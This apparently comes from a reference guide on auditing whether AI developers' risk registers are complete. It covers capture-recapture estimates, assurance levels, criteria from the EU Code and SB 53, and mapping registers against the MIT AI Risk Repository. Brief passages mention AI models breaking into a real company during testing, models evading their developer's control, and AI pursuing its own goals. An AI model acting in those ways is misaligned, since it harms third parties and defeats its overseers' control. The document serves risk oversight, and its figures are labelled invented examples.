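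A search for risks can cover every activity and still be poor. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, write that methods such as HAZOP do not guarantee completeness. They argue that only an approach covering the whole system, including its people, can do so. That seems too optimistic for frontier AI, where nobody has a full description of how the system works. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a conference paper on hazard reviews in the chemical industry, describes a "check the box" mentality that persists even though investigations keep finding hazards that reviews missed. Minutes of meetings therefore prove little about the quality of a search. Interviews also prove little, and the PCAOB doesn't accept questions to staff as sufficient evidence by themselves. Having other people repeat part of the search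 and comparing the results would be more informative.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then making a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two teams that search for hazards separately.

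In a hypothetical case, the company behind the example register asks two teams to list the hazards of its new AI agent. Team A finds 24, team B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists.

| | Team B found | Team B missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A found** | 12 | 12 |
| **Team A missed** | 8 | unknown |

Team A found 12 of team B's 20 hazards, or 60%. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, team A found about 60% of the total, so its 24 hazards imply a total of 40. Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, and multiply the two teams' counts and divide by the number shared:

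24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

The two teams found 32 different hazards between them, which leaves about 8 that neither found. The uncertainty is large even if every assumption holds. A version of the estimate by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a total of 39.4 hazards, with a 95% range of roughly 30 to 48, so the number still missing could be anything from none to 16.

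The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost certainly false for AI. Suppose there are really 60 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones.

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 40 | 60 |
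| Found by each team, on average | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.4 | 16.6 |
| Found by neither | 0.2 | 32.4 | 32.6 |

The estimate is now 22 × 22 ÷ 16.6, or about 29. The teams have found 27.4 hazards between them, so they would conclude that fewer than two remain, when about 33 do. Each team also appears to have found 75% of the hazards, although it found only 37%.

In general, if two teams are equally skilled and work independently, the estimate is roughly the true number of hazards times the square of the average chance of finding a hazard, divided by the average of the squared chances. Those last two quantities are equal only when every hazard is equally easy to find. Otherwise the estimate is too low, and the shortfall grows as the chances of finding different hazards diverge. Hazards without precedent are probably among the hard ones to find, since no one can recall them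 from a past accident or look them up on a checklist.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the teams divide the work between them, their lists will overlap less and the estimated number of remaining hazards will rise. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier experiment that extracted links between documents in two ways, by label and by name. Document authors needed to use only one of the two, so the overlap was small and the estimate was inflated. Failing to recognize the same hazard on different lists can have the same effect, so an auditor can't treat the estimate as a guaranteed minimum either.

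### How the estimates have worked in practice

Caseley and colleagues applied the method to real hazard logs. Two companies were competing for a British defence contract for equipment fitted to a land vehicle, and each kept its own log. Independent safety auditors compared the logs twice.

| | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
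| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

Nobody knew the true number of hazards, so nobody could check the final estimate that less than one was missing. A different auditor did the second comparison and might have matched hazards more generously than the first. Matching was sometimes difficult. For example, one contractor listed "human error" where the other listed a stressful environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. The contractors also followed the same safety standard and used similar methods, which Caseley and colleagues treat as a reason for confidence. This similarity does make the logs easier to compare, but it also makes both contractors more likely to have missed the same hazards.

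The comparison was useful even without the estimate. Each contractor had logged a hazard that the other missed, excessive vibration in one case and inadequate ventilation in the other. The defence ministry told the winning contractor about some of the hazards it may have missed.

Software researchers have compared capture-recapture estimates with the real number of defects. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) did this for inspections of requirements documents in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. The estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated the two-person case in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* and tested whether the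 estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's model did best and beat the usual practice of never inspecting again, so a poor estimate can still be good enough for deciding whether to keep looking.

The most relevant recent test, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), estimated how many of AI agents' actions were missing from every log and checked the estimates against a separate program's count. The 95% range included the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the runs discarded for technical faults count as failures. This accuracy depended on comparing the activity logs with a different kind of evidence, the final state of the agent's environment. With two activity logs alone, the range included the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed records from both.

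Theodoro also simulated a subtler failure by raising the loss rate by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the final state. The range then included the truth only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning.

Two safety teams in the same company may overlook the same risks, because they read the same papers, share threat models and may report to the same manager. The second team should come from outside and use a different method, for instance by starting from possible disasters if the first team started from the model's abilities.

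Both teams also need a wide enough scope. The Process Improvement Institute says it had pairs of equally expert teams analyse the same plant, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios the other found. If the teams' errors were independent, both would miss only about 0.25% of them. But if a client had told both teams to ignore start-up and shutdown, they could have agreed just as closely and missed most of the major accident scenarios.

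A small overlap between teams is decent evidence that a register is incomplete, provided that the teams had the same scope and the auditor matched their hazards carefully. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that it is complete. Neither result indicates how severe the missing hazards are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), a paper on software testing, distinguishes the number of remaining defects from the chance that a user will meet one. An auditor also needs to consider severity, because one missing catastrophic hazard could matter more than 30 missing minor ones.

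### The case against judging completeness at all

Some critics would say that even these limited conclusions give developers too much credit. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer argued that developers' frameworks assume more understanding of AI than anyone has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay as the three authors' own view. They reviewed five frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and objected that all relied on someone noticing a concrete problem before it was too late. Google DeepMind, for example, based its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm.

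In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that it was evaluating every threat that posed substantial risk. It left highly persuasive models out of the same policy's commitments because it thought nobody understood that capability well enough yet. Collman and colleagues replied that a poor understanding of a risk is no reason to think the risk is small. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but its August 2026 risk report still depends on the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient.

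Collman and colleagues want developers to publish a numerical estimate of total risk, including risks that nobody has thought of. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because if nobody understands AI well enough to list its dangers, there is little basis for estimating the risk from unlisted ones. They would accept a guess, as long as the company explained it and kept updating it. Such a guess might improve public debate, since critics could challenge it, but an auditor couldn't verify it.

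Their argument is convincing against any claim that a register contains every important risk. It matters much less to an auditor looking for specific omissions. They found their own example, the omission of persuasion, by reading one document closely.

Many risks that an organisation calls unknown are known to somebody. According to Collman and colleagues, the petroleum industry classes a risk as unknown if the institution did not expect it, even if some individual did. The severe accident missing from TEPCO's register was a risk of this kind, since the company and its regulator had already discussed what a tsunami could do. An auditor can find such risks by interviewing engineers and reading old warnings, but cannot find hazards that nobody has imagined.

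Another objection is that the scope keeps changing, since a developer may release a model or give its agents new tools during the audit. The basic capture-recapture method has the same difficulty because it assumes that the population stays fixed between the two catches. Financial auditors deal with change by reporting on the accounts as they stood on a chosen date. An AI auditor can also choose a date and name the models and uses covered, but this helps less than in finance because readers mostly want to know about the company's next model.

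The last objection is that an audit creates false comfort. A board that hears "complete against the regulator's list" may remember only "complete". Careful wording will reduce this danger only somewhat. But without an audit, the board would still hear the company's own assurances, with nobody independent to check them. The risk is also much lower when the auditor reports something missing than when the auditor finds nothing wrong.

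### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong opinion unlikely and states a positive conclusion, such as that the accounts are fairly presented. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and states only that they found nothing to suggest a serious error.

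Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a serious error. It equals the chance of such an error multiplied by the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. If those chances were 40% and 10%, the audit risk would be 4%.

An auditor can offer neither level for the claim that a register includes every important hazard. A frontier developer's register probably omits at least one, so the first chance is high, and nobody can measure the second for hazards unlike any found before. In the invented case with 40 hard hazards, there is an 81% chance that both teams miss any given hazard. It would take 29 independent teams to bring that chance below 5%, and a real auditor wouldn't know that each team had a 10% chance of finding each hazard.

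Limited assurance suits cases where the auditor could have become more certain by doing more work. It is less suited to unprecedented hazards, where the necessary evidence may not exist. An auditor who hardly looked could also truthfully report, as limited assurance allows, that nothing has come to light.

An auditor can give either level of assurance on narrower claims. They could give reasonable assurance that the register has an entry for every item on a named list or a documented reason for leaving it out, or that the company carried out the searches its own procedures require. Whether those searches were good enough is more a matter of judgement, so limited assurance will often be more realistic. The auditor can report a specific omission without either level of assurance, because it is a fact about one risk. The auditor should report a capture-recapture figure separately, with its assumptions,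 and give no assurance on it.

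## The criteria to audit against

Audit criteria describe what a good register, or a good search for risks, would look like. Agreeing on them with the company beforehand prevents disputes about scope and stops the auditor from shifting to whichever standard the register happens to pass or fail.

The choice of criteria can decide the result of an audit. The invented example register has 60 entries, but none for a model that manipulates a whole population, say before an election. The company could defend the omission by its own criterion, because manipulation might not reach its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An auditor using the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most capable models, could not accept the omission, because harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

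### What internal auditors must check

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, separate what auditors "must" do from what they "should" do, and much of the useful instruction about finding risks falls under "should."

The head of internal audit must consider how the company identifies and assesses significant risks, and must base the audit plan on a documented risk assessment done at least once a year. Auditors should also, though they are not required to, independently validate the key risks in the company's own system, rely on management's information only after concluding that its risk management works, and have a process for finding new and emerging risks. An auditor who mostly copied the example register's 60 entries into the yearly assessment would have a documented assessment, but would have skipped the step most likely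 to expose a missing risk. Better evidence would be working papers that list risks from interviews, incident logs and earlier audits, and note which ones the register lacks.

For each audit, Standard 13.2 requires auditors to identify significant risks to the objectives of the activity they are examining. Standard 13.4 requires them to assess whether the board and senior management have already set adequate criteria. If they have, auditors must use those criteria. Otherwise, auditors must identify better ones in discussion with the board or senior management, and can draw on laws, industry frameworks and the company's own policies. Working papers should record which criteria the auditors considered and how they judged them.

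This sensible procedure lets an auditor of an AI developer bring in outside criteria. But the IIA describes adequate criteria as, among other things, "aligned with the objectives of the organization", so an auditor who thinks management's criteria are too narrow has to argue partly from management's own objectives.

### What general risk standards ask of a company

COSO, a US body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a risk management framework that many companies use. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) has 20 principles, three of which apply directly to a risk register. Under Principle 10, the organisation identifies risks that affect "the performance of strategy and business objectives". Under Principle 11, it assesses their severity, and under Principle 15, it identifies and assesses changes that could substantially affect its strategy and objectives.

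These are short statements, and nearly any register could claim to satisfy the first two. The framework's longer text is a little more demanding. In *From Guidance to Action* (2026), a paper COSO commissioned, Luttenton, Samp and Stone quote its passages saying that a risk may have "a range of possible impacts" and that an organisation should try to identify triggers for reassessing severity. An auditor can test both. For the range, the auditor would look for an entry that gives more than one outcome, including a bad one. For the triggers, the auditor would look for a list of changes since the last review, such as a new model or new tools for agents, with a dated note for each showing that someone reconsidered the affected entries. BP's team at the Macondo well could not have produced such notes for the months before the blowout.

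Some of COSO's newer advice steers risk managers away from searching for rare hazards. Luttenton and colleagues describe a fictional risk manager, Ravi, who has five hours a week for the job. Ravi begins by asking what has changed, and the goal at this stage "isn't to search for every risk". He stops updating documents that nobody uses and narrows the register to risks tied to objectives. Luttenton and colleagues also warn against aiming for completeness in board reports, because important signals get lost in long ones.

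For most companies this is probably good advice. But Ravi's method depends on exceptions and broken trends in data the business already collects, and a hazard that has never occurred may not produce any. Luttenton and colleagues do recommend that assessments include at least one disruptive scenario and that boards hear about near misses. Those habits would help an AI developer, but only with risks that someone has already listed.

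COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends "living risk registers" that staff update whenever models, data or settings change, instead of waiting for the annual review. It calls for a new assessment before any significant change affects operations. It also recommends asking "what if" questions about each thing the AI does and keeping the resulting scenarios, partly so that auditors can use them as evidence.

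The guidance is for organisations that use generative AI in areas such as finance, compliance and operations. It covers risks such as false outputs, biased decisions, malicious prompts, dependence on vendors and deepfake fraud. An auditor of a frontier developer could use its rules about updating but should use another source for a list of catastrophic risks.

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the best-known international standard for risk management. It contains guidelines that any organisation can adapt, so a company can depart from them without breaking a rule. Under ISO (2018), a company first sets the scope, context and criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates risks and decides how to treat them. It monitors the process and keeps records throughout. Under the clause on identification, organisations should consider signs of emerging risks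 and the limits of their own knowledge, and identify risks whether or not they control the sources. If a developer says that it follows ISO 31000, the auditor can ask for a written scope and criteria that predate the list of risks, and for a record of what the company thought it did not know.

ISO marked the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 for revision in October 2024, so the auditor should name the edition used. A companion standard, IEC 31010, describes assessment techniques, including HAZOP and structured what-if methods, and helps companies choose among them. An auditor can use it to ask why a developer chose a particular technique and whether that technique suits unprecedented hazards.

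### When objectives define risk

These general sources all tie risk to the organisation's objectives. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the IIA's definition is nearly the same. The definition is popular because organisations as different as a bank and a hospital can use it, and because it spares them from listing events that wouldn't affect their objectives. But management chooses the objectives, and harm to people outside the organisation counts only if it affects one of those objectives.

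The two risks that TEPCO's head office recognised, lost public trust and lower operating rates, fit the ISO definition quite well. A severe accident would also have threatened public trust and operating rates, so the company could have included accidents under the same definition. But managers could also apply the definition while thinking about accidents mainly in terms of shutdowns and lawsuits.

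An example with invented figures shows how this can distort a register. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the epidemic does $100 billion of harm, which averages $100 million a year. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own average loss is at most $20 million a year, or $2 million if investigators would trace the attack to the model only one time in ten. A series of data-centre outages that costs the company $5 million a year would then rank above the epidemic. The register would still be an accurate and honest report of the risks to the company's finances.

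The first of three reasonable replies is that objectives can be broader than profit. ISO notes that they "can have different aspects and categories", and a developer whose stated mission is to benefit humanity has arguably already made mass casualties relevant to its objectives. An auditor should use this argument whenever the company's documents support it. But a mission statement seldom includes a threshold, so the auditor can't use it to decide whether a particular risk is serious enough for an entry.

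The four key risk areas that the head of internal audit must consider are reliable information, effective operations, the safeguarding of assets and compliance with the law. They cover harm to outsiders mainly through compliance with the law. The reply that auditors already have a duty to think about outsiders draws on broader statements by the IIA, which includes the public among an organisation's possible stakeholders and describes internal audit as enhancing its ability to serve the public interest.

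The third reply is that compliance is enough, because the law now requires frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks. This is the strongest reply, since managers cannot easily deny that legal compliance is one of their objectives. But it can still produce the wrong entry, such as "We fail to publish a required assessment", which describes a risk of being fined. Michael Power would call managing that risk secondary risk management. The register also needs an entry for the attack or accident that the law exists to prevent.

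The general standards help an auditor judge whether the company has a method, follows it and keeps records. They are less useful for deciding which risks belong in the register, so an auditor should not rely on them alone for that.

### The EU Code's open list

The EU's Code starts from harm to the public instead of the company's objectives. It is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's chapter sets out how a signatory has to identify such risks:

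1. The company compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. It starts from five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses what each risk on the list is like and what might cause it.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks from this model.
4. Whatever it decides, it adds the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

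The initial list is open-ended, and the examples in Appendix 1.1 range from major accidents to the concentration of power and non-human welfare. When compiling the list, the company has to consider serious incidents and near misses involving its own model and similar ones. Appendix 1.3 adds a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of risk. One is "lawlessness", a model's tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties that a person in its position would have.

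For example, by August 2026, another signatory with a similar model would have had to consider the break-ins by AI models during testing when compiling its list. Its staff could have classed them as a risk to public security and traced them to autonomy, access to tools and lawlessness. They might then have decided that such break-ins were too small to affect the EU market, or that they belonged under loss of control. Either decision would be arguable, but it would be much harder to defend having no record that anyone considered the question.

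The best evidence that a company followed Measure 2.1 is the longer list of risks it compiled before narrowing it down. An auditor should be suspicious if the final list contains only the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4. OpenAI's published taxonomy has the same four categories. This doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the open search, because a company could consider 50 other risks and reject them all for good reasons. With the longer list, an auditor could check in an afternoon whether that happened.

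Appendix 1.2 helps an auditor to question the rejections. Besides the three essential features of a systemic risk, it lists six characteristics that contribute to one:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the number of people the model reaches.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
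- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

If a company rejected a risk because it seemed improbable, the auditor can check whether anyone considered that the harm would be permanent. The appendix gives no scores or cut-offs, so two competent people could still disagree. The six criteria also don't include whether a risk is unprecedented, although a recital to the chapter asks signatories to extrapolate current trends when identifying risks.

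The essential features can exclude serious harms. A company could leave out a risk because older and weaker models also pose it, so it isn't specific to the most capable ones. That may be a correct reading of the Code, but the harm to people would be no less serious, so a company-wide register should still include the risk.

### Scenarios, estimates and updates in the Code

Measure 2.2 requires a signatory to develop scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies. Their number and level of detail must be "appropriate", which gives an auditor little to hold a company to. Britain's planners had a scenario for new infectious diseases, but it assumed only 200 deaths. A stricter auditor would ask for at least one scenario as severe as the company's threshold for catastrophe.

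Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of each risk's probability and severity, made with methods that are at least state of the art. The Commission accepts words as well as numbers, and gives "moderate" as an example of a risk score. The weak entry on biological misuse from the start of this reference, which rates likelihood "low" and severity "high", might therefore pass on format, but it would fail on method because it gives no reasoning for either rating.

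The Code has two review cycles, which an auditor should check separately. Measure 1.3 covers the company's framework, its general rules for managing systemic risk. The company must assess the framework within 12 months of putting the model on the market and every 12 months after that, or sooner if it has reason to think that it isn't following the framework or that the framework is inadequate. Every update to the framework needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. Measure 7.6 covers the report on a particular model, and normally requires an update every six months for the company's most capable models on the market. A serious incident, a near miss or a material change in the model's capabilities may require an earlier update. The annual framework assessment doesn't on its own show that anyone reviewed the risks themselves.

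The Code is weakest on excluded risks. In its model report, a company must describe how it identified risks and justify its conclusions about those it found, but no measure expressly requires it to list the risks it rejected. Measure 10.1 does require signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment. Dropping a potentially catastrophic risk is surely a key decision, though a company might disagree. The same measure lets companies keep this information in several places and compile it only when the EU's AI Office asks, so they need not have one central register.

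### California's narrower definition

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company assesses whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, including through the company's internal use of them. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

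This definition gives an auditor a firm minimum, and it covers harm to people regardless of who bears the loss. But a company could comply without looking for anything outside it. The definition excludes harm that builds up over many incidents, and it excludes population-wide manipulation unless that leads to one of the listed kinds of incident. A company could also argue that a novel risk was not "foreseeable", and so not covered, until someone had described it.

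### How the sources compare

| Source | Search for unlisted risks | Record of exclusions | Review interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA standards | Auditors should have a process for new and emerging risks | Auditors must tell the board why the audit plan omits a high-risk area; no such rule for the company's register | At least yearly, for the assessment behind the audit plan |
| COSO's 2017 principles | Only for risks to strategy and objectives | None | After substantial change; no fixed interval |
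| COSO's generative AI guidance | "What if" questions about each use | Scenarios kept, but no list of rejected risks | Whenever models, data or settings change |
| ISO 31000 | Advises considering emerging risks | General advice to keep records | Periodic; no fixed interval |
| EU Code | Required, from five broad types of risk | No explicit list; companies must track key decisions | 12 months for the framework; usually six for reports on the most capable models |
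| SB 53 | Not beyond the risks it defines | None | At least yearly, for the framework |

Only the EU Code clearly requires a company to search beyond a fixed list for harms to the public. None of the sources expressly requires the company to list the risks it considered and left out, which is probably the record an auditor looking for omissions would most want.

### A set of criteria to adopt

An auditor could combine the strongest parts of these sources and fill the gap on exclusions. Seven criteria would cover most of what matters:

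1. **Harm to outsiders counts in full.** The register's written scope includes it whether or not the company would bear the cost, and each catastrophic entry estimates it separately from the company's own losses.
2. **Every risk named in an applicable law or code has an entry.** If one doesn't, the company has a written reason. A table matching legal texts to entries is enough evidence.
3. **The company has searched beyond those names.** It can produce a dated list of other risks it considered, who compiled the list and what information they used, including incidents at other developers.
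4. **Each rejected risk has a reason.** The record shows who rejected it, when, and what would make them reconsider. It dates from the time of the decision, unlike the justification that Japan's nuclear regulator had operators write afterwards.
5. **Each catastrophic entry has a catastrophic scenario.** At least one scenario reaches the company's own threshold and specifies which controls it assumes are working.
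6. **Each estimate has a basis.** The entry gives a likelihood and a severity, as ranges where possible, and explains where they came from. "Nobody knows" is acceptable if the entry also explains how the company will act in the meantime.
7. **Reviews follow changes as well as the calendar.** Someone reviews each catastrophic entry at least every six months, and before a new model or a major new use, and logs what changed.

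Some of these criteria go further than any law or standard, so internal auditors can't impose them on their own authority. Under the IIA's procedure, they explain to the board or senior management why the existing criteria are inadequate, agree on better ones and put the agreement in writing. An outside auditor can put the criteria in the contract. Managers may object most to the first criterion, because it covers losses that never appear in the company's accounts. If they ask to exclude harm to outsiders from the audit, internal auditors should consider whether the request limits the scope of their work. If it does, and they can't resolve it with management, the head of internal audit must take it to the board. In the meantime, the auditor can test the register against SB 53 or the EU Code wherever they apply.

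The company can give the directors a short register they can use and keep the long list, with the reasons for rejecting risks, in a separate file that the auditor reads in full. This addresses another objection managers may raise, that these criteria would produce the bloated registers Luttenton and colleagues warn about. The objection would be fair if every rejected risk went to the board.

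## Comparing the register with outside lists of AI risks

Comparing the register with an outside list can reveal risks that somebody has already described but the company has left out. The auditor starts from the list and looks for matching entries in the register, just as a financial auditor looking for unrecorded sales starts from the orders instead of the ledger. This takes little time or money, because good lists are free and the example register has only 60 entries. But many lists contain few catastrophic risks, so a register can match most of a long list and still omit the risks that matter most.

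### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The most useful starting point is probably the AI Risk Repository, a free database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. The latest version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from March 2026, collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks.

The researchers found 17,288 records, mostly by searching databases in April 2024. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the researchers stopped screening after 7,945, when relevant ones no longer turned up. They accepted 43 documents from this screening and another 31 that experts recommended by December 2025. They recorded the risks in each document's own terms and sorted them into categories, starting with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models and revising it whenever too many risks didn't fit. The resulting taxonomy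 has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% |

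The repository is more useful for suggesting risks to consider than for measuring a register's coverage. A single reviewer categorized each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would categorize the risks the same way. About 13% of the entries fitted no subdomain because they were described too thinly or didn't describe a risk.

The database also has no information on likelihood or severity. Only 7% of the documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, while 60% mention cyberattacks and weapons. These percentages reflect what people have written about, so an auditor can't infer from them that multi-agent risks are less dangerous.

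### How much a single list covers

Slattery and colleagues found that the median document covered 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains. The broadest, a 2024 list by Gipiškis and colleagues, covered 20. It left out unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, devaluation of human work, and the welfare of AI systems.

The table below compares that list with five others in the repository. IBM's AI Risk Atlas lists risks for organisations that build or use AI. AIR 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, draws on government regulations and company policies. Li and colleagues, and Stanley and Lettie, built their lists from reported incidents. Hammond and colleagues wrote only about multi-agent risks. Slattery and colleagues made all the judgements in the table.

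| List | Subdomains covered | Cyberattacks and weapons | AI pursuing its own goals | Concentration of power | Multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gipiškis (2024) | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBM (2025) | 16 | No | No | No | No |
| Li (2025) | 15 | Yes | No | No | No |
| AIR 2024 | 11 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stanley (2024) | 6 | No | No | No | No |
| Hammond (2025) | 1 | No | No | No | Yes |

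IBM's list has twice the median coverage but includes none of the four risks on the right. It may be a good list for a bank that uses a chatbot, but a frontier developer could match every item on it without having considered a biological attack. A single reviewer did the sorting, so an auditor should check IBM's own text before relying on any particular "no".

Hammond's list covers less than any other in the table, but it is the one to use if the company's agents work with other agents. In one of its specific examples, driving models were trained on either American or Indian customs for yielding to emergency vehicles. The models shared the goal of clearing a path but blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

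An auditor should choose lists that cover each other's gaps. Together, Gipiškis's list and a 2025 list by Uuk and colleagues cover 22 of the repository's 24 subdomains, and IBM's list covers the other two. The auditor shouldn't treat these lists as independent confirmation of the repository, because all three are among its 74 sources. Many lists also borrow from one another. The repository includes three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, one of which was the starting point for the repository's categories.

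Incident databases offer a different kind of comparison because they record things that have gone wrong. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), Li and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported incidents, and Stanley and Lettie analysed 135. Neither list includes AI systems pursuing their own goals, as one would expect, since both were built from the public record before the break-ins by AI models during testing.

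Incident reports give an auditor specific events to look for in the register, such as a model breaking into a real company during a test, rather than a broad topic like "AI pursuing its own goals". The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that sorts reported incidents by domain, cause and severity. The initiative advises users to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks, and an auditor should do the same in the working papers. Omitting an incident that has happened elsewhere is a stronger finding than omitting a predicted risk, because the company can't call the incident speculative.

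An auditor could reasonably compare the example register with the MIT repository for breadth, Hammond's list for agents, an incident tracker, and the four risks specified in the EU Code.

### Mapping the register

The auditor should first save a dated copy of each list, because lists change. The MIT repository has had four versions since August 2024, growing from 43 source documents to 74. The numbering also varies. In the March 2026 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses the two numbers. An auditor who used the website's numbering and wrote "4.2: covered" after finding an entry on fraud could lead a colleague using the paper to believe that the register covered weapons.

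The auditor should next mark which items on the list could be catastrophic, and do so before opening the register so that its contents can't influence the choice. The auditor can check this judgement against the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey of experts on which risks would cause the most severe harm.

The auditor maps between the list and the register in both directions. Starting from the list, the auditor looks for register entries that cover each subdomain. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in only the most relevant category, which keeps a database tidy, but in an audit one entry can match several subdomains. An entry on biological weapons, for example, can concern both misuse and a model's dangerous capabilities.

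Checking each register entry against the outside list shows which entries have no match. Most of these will be commercial risks, such as a chip shortage, and need no further attention. If an unmatched entry is about a model's behaviour, the auditor should discuss it with the entry's owner. It might describe a hazard that staff noticed before anyone published it, in which case the auditor should ask whether they have seen others like it. Or it might be too vague to match to anything on the list.

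Two people should do the mapping without seeing each other's answers. If one judges 15 of the 24 subdomains covered and the other 17, and they agree that 14 are covered and 6 are missing, they disagree on the remaining 4.

| | Second person: covered | Second person: missing |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: covered** | 14 | 1 |
| **First person: missing** | 3 | 6 |

They agree on 20 of 24, or 83%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, because both of them say "covered" most of the time. If each had given the same number of "covered" answers at random, they would have agreed on about 55%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses how much of the remaining distance they achieved:

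(0.833 − 0.552) ÷ (1 − 0.552) = 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the usual conventions 0.63 is respectable, but with only 24 items the estimate is rough. The four disputed subdomains are more informative, because people tend to disagree about a match when an entry names a topic but no event. A dispute therefore often reveals a defect in the entry.

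The final record should list each subdomain as a full match, a partial match or a gap. A subdomain marked as potentially catastrophic should count as a full match only if an entry includes at least one scenario that reaches the company's own threshold. Without this rule, Britain's entry for new infectious diseases, with its 200 deaths, would have counted as covering a pandemic.

The last step is to ask the company the reason for each gap and when it recorded that reason. Good reasons include that the risk is outside the register's written scope, that a named entry covers it under another heading, or that someone estimated the harm and found it below the threshold.

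CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a much larger mapping of this kind, in which CSET and the MIT team sorted more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents by the risks they cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a free tool that shows the risks, reported incidents and governance documents for each subdomain side by side. If a company calls a gap too speculative to record, an auditor can check the tool for related incidents and laws.

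### The result for the example register

In the invented example, the two people settle their disputes and agree that the register covers 15 of the 24 subdomains, or 62.5%. The auditor had marked eight subdomains as potentially catastrophic, meaning they could plausibly lead to mass deaths or an irreversible outcome. The register covers six of those eight, or 75%.

| Potentially catastrophic subdomain | Closest entry | Result |
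|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | Theft of model weights | Full |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Biological weapons assistance | Full |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Loss of control over an agent | Full |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Biological weapons assistance | Full |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Data-centre outages | Partial: counts lost revenue but not harm to hospital patients |
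| Competitive dynamics | A rival launches first | Partial: counts lost customers but not the danger of rushed testing |
| Concentration of power | None | Gap |
| Multi-agent risks | None | Gap |
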